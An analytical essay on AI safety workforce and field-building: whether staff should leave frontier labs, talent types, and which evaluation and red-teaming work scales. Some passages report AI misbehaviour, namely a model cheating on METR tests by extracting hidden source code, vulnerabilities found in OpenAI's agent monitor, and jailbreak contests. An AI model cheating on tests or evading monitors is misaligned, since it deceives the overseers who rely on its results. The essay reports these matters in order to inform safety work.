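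The main question also excluded opportunity cost, meaning whatever else Cotra and the researchers could have done with their time. One enthusiastic participant thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do. A favourable vote therefore suggests that a project is unlikely to backfire, but the project could still take people away from something more useful.

### Lending credibility to AI companies

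People who work with an AI company can make it look safer than it is. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* calls this "align-washing". A company can point to its alignment work to seem responsible, and so avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers.

Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, gives the example of a grant that bought Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. It was one of Open Philanthropy's largest past grants, and may have cost more than the whole field was then spending on technical safety research. The seat gave a safety-minded funder some say in how OpenAI was run, but it also associated the field's biggest funder with a company trying to build very powerful AI.

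Douglas thinks that many small incentives push people towards working with the companies and away from publicly holding them to account. Junior researchers are wary of criticising frontier labs, newcomers want mentors who work there, and some people reportedly apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at a lab. Williams (2026) likewise argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies. If they are right, the field already has too much of the deference that Bostrom and colleagues warn about.

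A sceptic might reply that companies don't need these researchers for their image. Much of the ordinary work of finishing a product involves getting a model to do what people want, for example by stopping it from flattering users or cheating on tasks. Most people who do this work are not thinking about catastrophes and would not resign over them. A company that lost its whole alignment team could still show this work to politicians and call it alignment.

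### Should safety researchers work at frontier labs?

The argument became much more public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute a surge in public attention to AI risk to both the resignation and the company chief executives who called for a slowdown a few days later.

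Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, and explained the decision in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Benton thinks even holding AI progress to its present pace could be a win, but doubts politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

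In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further. His open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He writes that he played down the dangers for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He argues that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also repeats Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safe.

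Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He offers those who leave an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it and similar groups lack time and people.

Joe Carlsmith had made the opposite move a year earlier. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He goes through the objections in turn:

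- *Frontier labs do more harm than good.* Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. In any case, he thinks a person can do good at an organisation that is harmful overall.
- *The priority should be to restrain AI development, and outsiders are better placed to do it.* He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but believes the world also needs to learn how to make AI safe. Labs can also help with restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger.
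- *Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people.* Carlsmith considers this a real problem and accepts that he is adding to it.
- *Employees can't speak freely.* He arranged to need Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and says he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he ended up unable to write as he wished.
- *The job will distort his judgement.* He plans to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic, and to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave. He admits that some risk remains.

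In *Against SURA* (2026), a later defence of staying at the leading AI companies, Scott Alexander compares two plans. The first is a global pause on AI development, which he agrees offers the best chance of survival. The second is a backup in case nobody stops the race. The leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, would pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts, and use AI systems almost as capable as a superintelligence to do alignment research. Alexander admits that the backup is dangerous. But it needs good alignment teams in those companies, and he thinks emptying the teams would ruin it while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

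Holden Karnofsky makes a related point about whole companies. He believes that many AI developers don't want to slow down, and that if Anthropic dropped out, they would welcome a better chance of winning and easier recruiting. Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president. Most of the people in this dispute have a stake in it, since Bengio needs staff and Benton and Carlsmith were each defending a choice they had already made.

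The dispute is largely about what would change if someone left a lab. If the lab can easily replace a safety researcher with someone just as careful and skilled, it is no less safe and another organisation gains a good researcher. If the replacement cares less about safety, the departure may do harm. But if the lab can't replace an engineer who makes models more capable, AI development slows down, which Bengio would welcome. The case for staying is therefore strongest for people whose safety work is possible only inside a lab, as Carlsmith believes his is, and weakest for people who mostly make the product better.

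People who leave and people who stay can also reinforce each other. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss because people who had kept their jobs backed it. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion within their own companies. This was possible only because some people who shared Coxon's fears had stayed.

### Drawing people into a fashionable agenda

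A popular research agenda can do harm by attracting people who would otherwise have done something more valuable. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2026 that interpretability had harmed the field in this way. McAleese counted 122 of about 600 technical FTEs working on interpretability in 2025, more than on any other topic on his list.

One explanation for interpretability's popularity comes from a commenter on the forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy*, who writes that it offers well-defined projects, quick feedback and visible progress. Most research that could help align a far more capable AI offers none of these, and the commenter calls it "utterly soul grinding". Much the same features that attract people to interpretability let a task absorb many people. If people fill the easiest places first, the field may therefore neglect its hardest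 problems, even if each newcomer chooses sensibly.

Diverting a small number of people can matter a great deal to a neglected topic. If a quarter of those 122 FTEs would otherwise have gone to a problem with only ten people working on it, that problem would have had about forty.

The main weakness of this argument is that researchers are not interchangeable. Somebody who enjoys running experiments on models may be poor at developing theory, and might have left the field if theory had been the only choice. Theory loses only the people who could have done either, and nobody knows how many there were.

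*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published on a Stanford website, defends the research because experts are bad at predicting which topics will matter. Generating text was once a niche topic and now practically defines AI. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest topic in the field almost overnight in 2022. Having seen such changes, the writer worries that steering people away from a topic will do damage if the topic turns out to be significant. This is a good reason to keep some people on every serious agenda, but it gives little guidance on how many. It also applies to the neglected topics.

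Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends interpretability because he believes recent advances mean researchers might understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. If he is right, the people who went into interpretability may have chosen the best field.

Some of the most practical results so far have come from simple methods. In experiments by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, basic probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated techniques. The probes are cheap enough to run on everything a model does, whereas using another language model as the monitor might cost a hundred times as much. This supports interpretability as a source of tools, but it also gives some support to the critics, since a simple probe does not require anyone to understand the whole model.

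Some interpretability researchers have changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from the problems that matter most for making advanced AI go well, then choosing those that interpretability researchers are well placed to solve. Its main example is work at Anthropic that altered a model's internal activity to make the model less aware that it was being tested. Researchers can limit the harm a research fashion does if they change direction when the evidence changes.

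### What keeps the risk small

All AI safety work carries some risk of making things worse. Even reading a model's conversations to find lies the model has told helps its developer improve the product. But the risk varies greatly between projects.

Adding people is less risky when those who gain most from the results are not trying to build stronger AI. For example, a method for checking whether a company has kept its safety promises is more useful to a regulator than to an engineer. The risk is also lower when someone can correct a mistake before it spreads. This is often not possible in security work, where a single weak point can compromise the whole system. It may not be possible in public campaigns either, since a clumsy one can provoke a political backlash. If an action can't be undone, it helps to require several people with different backgrounds to agree to it first.

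People do less harm if they are free to change their minds. A researcher whose savings are all in one company's shares will find it harder to criticise the company or resign. Recruiting newcomers from outside AI safety also avoids taking people away from the field's other projects, although the newcomers may still take up a supervisor's time.

A retired accountant who compares AI companies' published promises and reports would meet nearly all these conditions. Almost none would apply to a gifted theorist who leaves alignment research to improve a frontier lab's best model and takes most of the salary in shares.

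## What kinds of people do technical research teams need?

Few research teams have an opening for a gifted theorist. When MATS, a research training programme, asked employers in 2024 whom they wanted to hire, most wanted people who could run experiments quickly. By late 2025 many employers expected this to change.

MATS began as a pilot with five participants and now works in Berkeley, London and Washington. It describes its main programme as a full-time fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, in which fellows work on research projects with one or more mentors. Some fellows then get an extension of six months or more.

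### The two interview studies

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, lasting from half an hour to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. They published what they took to be the consensus but not how many interviewees held each view, so a reader can't tell a near-unanimous opinion from a narrow majority. They left out governance organisations because they weren't confident they had enough data on them.

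In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and tried to include AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Teichman also analysed the interviews and wrote the report, which he presents as a synthesis of impressions. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on governance come from a few interviews.

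Both studies relied on established people, and neither sought out the applicants those people had turned away. MATS also has an interest in the results, because it trains researchers for these employers and both reports end by asking for donations. A finding that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring helps MATS raise money. But MATS had little reason to exaggerate less convenient findings, such as employers' view that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether somebody can work independently.

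### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

yams and colleagues sort researchers into three types, though they warn that experienced people often fit more than one.

A Connector creates new research agendas by linking theory and experiment. For example, a Connector might worry that a model behaves well only while it believes someone is testing it. They would first spend months reading and arguing about how such a model would act differently from an honest one. They would then design an experiment that could prove the worry wrong, and plan the research to follow if it didn't. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is one of the Connectors yams and colleagues name.

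An Iterator runs experiments quickly within an existing agenda. Fellows at Anthropic did this kind of work on "subliminal learning". They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on the numbers, it came to prefer owls too. Further experiments showed that the effect survived rigorous filtering of the numbers, that the numbers could also transmit harmful tendencies, and that the effect occurred only when both models started from the same base model.

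An Amplifier makes other researchers more productive. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people, gives each fellow weekly support from a research manager. The manager helps narrow the project to something feasible, deals with whatever is holding it up, and advises on careers. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that Amplifiers can read and understand a technical paper but their jobs are less technical than a researcher's.

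According to yams and colleagues, organisations often hire Amplifiers who have little experience of AI safety, because many industries teach people to manage. Iterators can come from other technical fields, but may need six months or more of training. Hiring a Connector from outside the field is nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it in conversation with others who already can.

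Iterators are also easier to recognise. An employer can compare two applicants' papers and code, or see which of them finishes a programming test faster with the same score. Most interviewees thought spotting a good Connector took several experts and weeks of conversation.

### What employers wanted in 2024

The ranking below is now more than two years old.

| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
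|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Frontier labs had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run. Very small organisations could not afford many managers, and their founders usually did the managing. At around 20 staff this stopped working, and they needed someone to run projects and look after people. Some growing organisations had noticed that researchers with strong visions were often bad at compromise, so they preferred managers who cooperated well and knew a little about AI safety.

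The row on independent research reflects what funders wanted. They had plenty of talented applicants, but too many proposed their own speculative agendas, and the funders would rather have paid for more work on a few promising agendas. Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the labs did, especially Connectors who could relate today's language models to older ideas about AI.

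A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking. The team's most important vacancy was for managers, and the commenter expected a shortage of them to limit the team's growth. The commenter also thought the study undervalued research engineers, without whom one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible.

One of the study's authors replied that a manager lets a team take on five to ten more Iterators, so a new team might need one or two managers and five to ten Iterators. On this view, a manager accounts for about half the team's output, and is worth two and a half to five ordinary employees if the team could not have hired the Iterators without one. The table is therefore a poor guide to the value of one more hire, because a team can want more Iterators than any other type and still gain most from hiring one manager.

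### Why experiments can use more people than new agendas

Subliminal learning is a good example of how one discovery makes work for many people. Others can test whether the effect appears with different traits, kinds of training data and filters. Five traits, four kinds of data and three filters make 60 combinations. A researcher can test one without knowing how the other 59 are going, and a second team can check the result by repeating the training. Each additional researcher contributes about as much as the last until the remaining combinations are unlikely to surprise anyone.

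The work of developing a new agenda, like that of developing any new theory, is much harder to divide among many people. Beginners also take a long time to become useful. According to yams and colleagues, Connectors need a wide knowledge of the literature and regular debate with experienced people, who have little time to spare. An aspiring Connector may therefore take up a lot of supervisors' time while producing little during training.

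Finding an agenda is also closer to best-shot work. Most small safety organisations form around one Connector's idea, and the founder hires others to pursue it. A second Connector with a different idea would compete for the same staff and computing power. One interviewee, asked whether an organisation could use another person with big ideas, said the ideas would have to be really good, because there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas".

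In a discussion of the study, one author recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. These numbers come from memory and describe what interviewees wished for, but they show much more demand for Iterators than for Amplifiers or Connectors.

A reader objected that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably made most of the easy discoveries, so another Iterator will add less. The author answered that each agenda could probably take more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money, and that returns might not fall much until the number was a few orders of magnitude higher. Taken literally, that would put perhaps a hundred times as many people on one topic as McAleese counted in the whole technical field, and nothing in the interviews supports a number that large.

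The same author also judged that a team of five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators. If so, the number of Iterators an agenda can use depends on who else is working on it.

### Does the field lack new agendas?

Another reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company that already has one will say it needs no more, even if the economy would benefit from more companies. Similarly, AI safety could be short of new agendas even if no employer advertises for someone to invent one.

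The reply was that yams and colleagues had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations, because that depends on complicated questions about the field's overall strategy. This largely concedes the point, since their ranking shows where an applicant was likely to find a job in 2024, but not how many agendas the field should have.

A new agenda can also create jobs. Suppose 20 aspiring Connectors each spend two years looking for one, and only two succeed. The other 18 will have spent a combined 36 years on ideas that failed. But if each successful agenda can use 50 Iterators, the two together can use 100. The search looks less worthwhile if those 18 people would have made good Iterators, or if nobody is available to manage the 100.

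Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research, and praised people who had taken the risk anyway, including those whose work had led nowhere. Shlegeris replied that he was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, but struggled to think of other ambitious directions he wished the field encouraged more. Rewarding ambition in general may therefore attract more of the speculative proposals that funders already had too many of.

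Some agendas come from people who started as Iterators. yams and colleagues put Neel Nanda in that group in 2024. The following year, he and seven co-authors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. yams and colleagues had advised MATS to favour Iterators partly because experienced ones often do well in a Connector's role.

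By late 2025 MATS had moved closer to its critics' view. MATS Research suggested that training people who can set agendas may be worth more to the field than training more people to work on existing ones. MATS now also runs a salaried residency for researchers with long-term agendas of their own. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), it takes up to 30 people a year, for six months to two years each.

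### Too few people to supervise

In their 2024 study, yams and colleagues set out to check a common claim that AI safety is mainly short of research leaders. They found it partly true, mostly for medium-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than original ideas. The main finding of the 2025 study was a shortage of senior people. MATS Research reports that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, even when there is money to hire more.

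Employers respond by hiring experienced researchers who need hardly any supervision, can choose their own problems and can contribute straight away. This makes sense for each employer, but if they all do it, fewer juniors get the training they need to become supervisors, and the shortage continues. More applicants would not end it, just as they did not in the hypothetical field of 100 senior researchers.

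Some of the larger organisations had people free to supervise newcomers despite the shortage, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in a single MATS summer programme, and that MATS turned down about 80% of them after thirty advisers reviewed the applicants. He said that at least 100 of the mentors who miss out are good enough, and that he passes their names to other programmes. He still considers mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

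Both could be true, because guiding a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. But if 100 good mentors have no fellows, part of the shortage must come from a lack of funded places. More funding should be able to fix that part.

Kidd thinks the easiest improvement would be to recruit more Amplifiers. He knows of programmes for people who want to found AI safety organisations, but of no clear route for training Amplifiers. Relatively few former MATS fellows have become Amplifiers. Kidd counts himself as an Amplifier, so he is recommending more people like himself, but the Anthropic team's difficulty in finding managers gives his view some independent support.

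### Whom employers trust

A bad hire wastes the time of the people an organisation can least spare. MATS Research found that employers therefore gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a researcher they knew and trusted, than to degrees, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were little use because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

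A fellowship gives employers this kind of evidence, because a known researcher watches the candidate work for months. Interviewees wanted mentors to write a standard assessment of each fellow at the end, covering qualities such as speed, independence and clarity in writing and speech. That would help people whose mentors are known to employers, but not a capable engineer in a city with no AI safety organisations, unless a remote programme found them a mentor.

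Employers disagreed about how long a trial should last. Some wanted more than three months to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Either change could help employers choose better candidates, but it would not increase the number of supervisors.

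Employers found research taste the hardest quality to teach. It means being able to pick a promising question, keep the project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant advice. They also wanted better training in machine learning and more practice with large shared codebases. Some newcomers did not know when quick, rough code was good enough and when it had to last. Interviewees suggested letting fellows make changes to a large codebase alongside other engineers, so they would meet these problems before applying for jobs.

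### Research and production at frontier labs

Safety work at a frontier lab includes two different jobs. A researcher might show that a new training method makes a model refuse more harmful requests. An engineer then has to build the method into the company's product without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS Research concludes that nobody outside the labs can study this second job properly, because it depends on the labs' own systems.

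Labs mostly fill these production jobs internally, with engineers who have years of experience and already know the company's software. A MATS fellow has a better chance of getting a research job, especially with a speciality such as evaluating language models. Even the research jobs require very good programming. yams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many software developers would risk "drowning" in a frontier lab's codebase.

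Someone who wants to make a lab's products safer may therefore do better to become an excellent software engineer first. But they could spend years on work that has little to do with safety, and might never move into safety work.

### What AI tools might change

Some teams at frontier labs told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. AI agents were starting to write entire features on their own. Senior engineers gained more from this than junior ones because they noticed the AI's bad designs and told it what to fix. Junior engineers tended to accept what it produced, and someone later had to rewrite it.

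Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people with research taste, good judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations in the study thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. MATS Research later commented that labs still wanted Iterators but were increasingly looking for a mixture of Iterator and Connector.

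If AI systems run the experiments, the shortage of senior people could get worse. Iterators develop taste by running many experiments and seeing which of their guesses were wrong, so juniors may get less practice at the skill employers want. The shortage could also ease, since a junior who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take has more chances to learn. The interviews were about employers' expectations, so they aren't evidence of which effect is larger.

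The forecasts deserve caution. Interviewees in 2024 made differing predictions about future needs. When a reader of the 2025 study asked how well the earlier one had held up, MATS Research said it had not formally checked. Its impression was that the three types still made sense and that the emphasis was shifting. Some of the apparent shift may be due to the two studies interviewing different mixes of people.

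### Gaps in governance skills

The 2025 study also found a shortage of people who understand both AI and government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what regulators can do or how Congress differs from the executive branch. MATS Research argues that reading can't fill the whole gap, because people learn when to raise an issue and how to work with both parties by practicing under somebody experienced.

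Much of the work is explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings and short memos. Interviewees thought successful candidates could also get on with people who disagreed with them, settle for part of what they wanted, and keep going when the process was frustrating. Some analytically strong candidates struggled because they could not do these things. The study recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, and describes this as far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. Each placement would need a host, which would also take up an experienced person's time.

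### Which topics newcomers learn

Fellowships train many future researchers, so their projects suggest what those researchers will know. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected the publicly listed projects and mentors of four programmes (MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. Garg had been applying for AI safety research jobs, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a bet by the field on what its next researchers should learn.

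Interpretability is one of the themes, but some programmes cover a much wider range. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026 and included biosecurity for the first time. AI Safety Camp, where people work online in teams, had a project to start a YouTube channel of short videos. Kidd says the MATS organisers deliberately include some mentors with unusual agendas, so its list partly reflects what they think other people neglect.

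Project lists can't show how many people learn each topic. A team works on each AI Safety Camp project, a MATS mentor may take several fellows full-time, and a SPAR project takes up part of somebody's week. SPAR had more than 130 projects in one round, so it could dominate a simple count even if its fellows spent fewer hours on research than MATS fellows. The lists also don't show which projects found fellows, or what the fellows did afterwards.

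A team's work can also change in important ways without its label changing. The label "interpretability" would have fitted the Google DeepMind team's projects both before and after the team changed its approach.

The lists also don't measure what the field needs, because they depend on which senior researchers offer to mentor and which of them the programmes accept. A topic with 20 willing mentors may appear 20 times, while a topic that no senior researcher works on may not appear, even if an additional person would contribute more to it.

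## Can testing, security and software verification use large workforces?

Some safety work needs no mentor. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 questions for testing AI models. Hundreds of mathematicians, scientists and other specialists wrote the questions, and they did not need to know anything about AI safety. METR also tests models, but it had only about 35 staff in August 2026 and said it could not find enough people to hire. Writing questions can use many more people than the part of testing that METR does.

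### The jobs in an evaluation

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI systems can do AI research without human help, since that might speed up progress beyond anyone's control. To make this testable, someone has to decide which research skills matter most. Other people write tasks that need those skills, and professionals attempt the tasks to show how hard they are for humans. Engineers run the models on the same tasks. Someone then checks that the scores are correct and that no model cheated, and someone decides what the scores mean for the government's question.

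| Job | Can many people share it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | No | A poor choice wastes everyone else's work |
| Writing tasks | Yes, once specialists have set the rules | Somebody has to check every answer |
| Measuring human performance | Yes | Long tasks are expensive and need skilled people |
| Running models | There is little to share | Software does most of it |
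| Checking results | Partly | Some faults are of a kind nobody expected |
| Interpreting results | No | It takes knowledge of the tests, the statistics and the threat |

The table's answers come from the four tests of division, checking, supervision and damage. Choosing the threat does badly on nearly all of them. Two groups that choose separately may both leave out the skill that matters, which makes the rest of the evaluation useless, and nobody may notice for years. Writing the evaluation's tasks does much better. A chemist can write a question without knowing what the historians are writing, and one bad question among 2,500 hardly changes a model's score.

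### Writing questions

The exam had 22 organisers, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 for each question in the final set. Every question has a short or multiple-choice answer, so a program can mark it.

Leading AI models tried each question first, and the organisers rejected it if the models got it right. Several reviewers with graduate training then gave feedback, and the organisers and other experts made the final decision. Each review took about three to five minutes. At five minutes each, one person could review 2,500 questions in about 210 hours, or just over five working weeks.

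Five minutes is rarely enough to solve a problem at the edge of human knowledge, and later audits found many mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the physics questions and found that the official answer to 16 of them was wrong or made no physical sense.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several AI models then made eight attempts at each question, so that the auditors could look for disagreements with the official answer. In-house experts made the final decision and passed 668 questions without changes. Another 1,143 had faults, which two separate teams of experts repaired, and a further group chose between the repairs. Nobody could settle whether the remaining 689 were correct.

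Some questions needed repair because they were ambiguous or left out an assumption, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of the official answers were wrong. The auditors repaired questions only in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences, and put doubtful ones from other subjects among the 689. All the auditors worked for Alibaba, whose models are tested on the exam, although their corrections raised the scores of the eight models tested by 7 to 10 percentage points on average.

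The organisers probably raised the error rate by keeping only questions that models failed. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question looks hard. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The organisers then keep 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

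A large workforce can write test questions, but the organisers need to plan time for checking them. If two specialists had spent two hours each on every question, checking the exam would have taken 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Many people could share that work if each knew the right subject. Zhai and colleagues published the 689 unsettled questions with labels for the kind of expertise each one needs, so a specialist can choose one to work on in their spare time.

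### Measuring how long people take

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, so a model with a five-hour horizon completes roughly half the tasks that take an expert five hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that METR got many of these human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. The professionals used the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. It kept 286 of about 460 attempts, dropping failures, attempts at tasks outside the study, and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

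This work is close to ideal for a large group. Each person works alone, a reviewer can check a recording, and METR can discard a bad attempt. But as models improve, the tasks have to get longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that contractors had mostly needed eight hours or less for the original tasks. At $100 an hour, three attempts at an eight-hour task cost $2,400. Three attempts at a task that takes a month of full-time work cost $48,000, and few good engineers are available for a whole month.

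One result is that METR has to estimate more of the human times. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the Open Philanthropy survey and has since joined METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had more often estimated the human times for those. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

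More paid attempts would narrow some of this uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results without treating the human times as exact. The rate at which the horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. METR had averaged only the successful attempts, and accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon might really be about 5 hours or 28 hours.

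But extra people can't correct a flaw in how METR assigned the tasks. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, those tasks will look shorter than they are, however many attempts it pays for. This could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more of METR's data.

More people would not settle what the times mean, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes turned out to be almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people half an hour. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Readers who don't know this could misjudge how fast AI is improving. Finding it required careful statistical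 analysis but no new human attempts at the tasks.

### Red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Some red teaming is open to large numbers of people. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, about 2,200 people tried to make eight language models break their rules. They took short turns at laptops, chose challenges from a list and submitted their successful attempts for judges to check.

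The work at such an event is easy to divide among many people, because participants don't need to know what the others are trying. A page of instructions is enough supervision. Failed attempts do no harm, and participants use only models that the organisers have chosen to open to testing. Judging the results takes the most work, especially if hundreds of people report the same weakness. A second thousand participants will also find fewer new problems than the first, unless they speak other languages or know about other subjects.

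Some red teaming needs only a few, highly trusted people. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI could hardly have invited 2,200 strangers to do this, because anyone who knows how to get past the monitoring could help an agent or a thief avoid it. The testers also had to know what a misbehaving agent might try, which few people have studied.

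### The expert core

METR's staff do most of the evaluation jobs that are hard to split among many people. Business Insider visited its Berkeley office in the summer of 2026. According to a summary of that report by the Chinese finance site 金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said she would like a team many times larger and could raise the money for it, but there were too few suitable people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, and that he would be delighted if the whole field grew tenfold.

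The shortage is partly related to money. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its salaries were close to those at AI companies but didn't include shares, which can be worth a great deal. METR also refuses donations from frontier labs and their employees to protect its independence. Painter thought more company staff might join if governments set clear rules for testing, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, many of the people METR wants already work for the labs.

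These people are scarce partly because they have to notice problems that no written rule covers. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model cheated repeatedly, for instance by extracting hidden source code to find the right answers. A program that only compared the model's answers with the correct ones would have marked those answers as correct.

Good evaluations are also hard to design. As part of an update to its time horizons in November 2026, METR had AI models propose new evaluations. Its researchers scored the proposals and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article. The same models can finish long programming tasks, which suggests that designing evaluations takes a different ability, though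 it doesn't show how well a newly hired human would do. Even describing the results takes many experienced people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven contributors, equal to almost a third of METR's staff in August.

Access also limits how many people can do this work. In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices, gave them company equipment and let them use its internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. These six people are about a sixth of METR's August headcount, and they are inside only one company. Each additional visitor could also leak what they see.

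New laws may soon increase demand for auditors. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require outside groups to check each year whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, and to evaluate their models for catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to do this. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of those skills, says that very few people can answer both technical questions and questions about how a company governs itself.

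The number of evaluators needed may still be small compared with the number of people who wrote *Humanity's Last Exam*. If ten companies each needed three evaluations a year, and each evaluation took six people two months, the work would create 30 full-time jobs, nearly as many as there are at METR. Those jobs would be hard to fill, but with thousands of applicants, few would get one.

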